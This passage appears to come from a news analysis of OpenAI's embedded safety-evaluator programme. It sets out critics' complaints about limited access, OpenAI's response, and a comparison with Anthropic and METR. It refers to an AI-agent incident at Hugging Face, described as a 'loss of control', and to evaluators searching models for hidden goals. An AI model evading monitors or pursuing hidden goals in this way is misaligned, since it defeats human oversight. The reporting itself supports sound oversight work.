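Many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that evaluators learn from talking to employees what they have failed to ask about.

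Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired made the same criticism. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment.

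Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so the former employees' main point doesn't rest on their word alone. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, which reportedly fired them over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

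He also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) Nathan Calvin calls the METR project extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

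OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there was a process for obtaining statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

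The reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could offer METR broader access a month earlier, when there were no standards either. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic has given this access to only one organisation, while OpenAI is dealing with four at once. Still, the terms of Anthropic's agreement are closer to what both companies promised.

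### Lessons from the Hugging Face investigation

Narrower terms of access can limit an investigation, as they did in the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted the inquiry. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not query the model involved.

Three people working for six days have 18 working days between them. According to METR's report of August 2026, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the investigators had spent eight hours a day doing nothing but reading these, they would have had about seven seconds for each:

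(18 × 8 × 3,600) / 70,000 ≈ 7.4

They therefore had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. The investigators disclosed these weaknesses, so readers could take them into account.

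Apollo's pilot team will have six people working full time for four months, or about 500 working days, nearly 30 times as many as the Hugging Face team. But they have four broad questions to answer about many models, so they will probably depend on AI agents for some of the reading too. More time also doesn't make up for missing access, such as when the answer to a question is in a Slack conversation that Apollo can't read.

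### Other developers and the rules

Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced embedded evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists company partnerships for evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. Google did let AVERI test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secure hardware, but that test covered only the model's answers.

METR also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without any involvement from the companies. Both developers publish weights, so METR didn't need their permission.

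Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to independent reviews. The accord is voluntary, so a company that offered only a narrow review would not be breaking the law. OpenAI cites the accord in support of its programme and describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". An assessor can examine many safety controls, such as filters and monitors, without seeing a model's activations. OpenAI could therefore meet this commitment, as described, without giving anyone white-box access.

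Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord. He is concerned, however, that OpenAI's announcement refers to the accord but not to Altman's earlier, stronger promise. If the accord becomes the standard for judging these programmes, employee-level access will be optional.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says more about what evaluators need. It calls for "appropriate" access for third-party evaluations, but doesn't make clear what this means in practice. A developer could argue that an API with the safety filters switched off is appropriate for a minor update, while an evaluator looking for a hidden goal in a much more capable model could argue that only access to activations is appropriate. The three levels of access in the previous section were an attempt to define the word more precisely, and only the highest includes activations.

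Neither the accord, as OpenAI describes it, nor the word "appropriate" in the EU code gives outside evaluators a clear right to white-box access, so they still need the developer's consent. Courts may obtain some evidence without that consent. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not have shown an invited assessor, but usually only after the harm has occurred.
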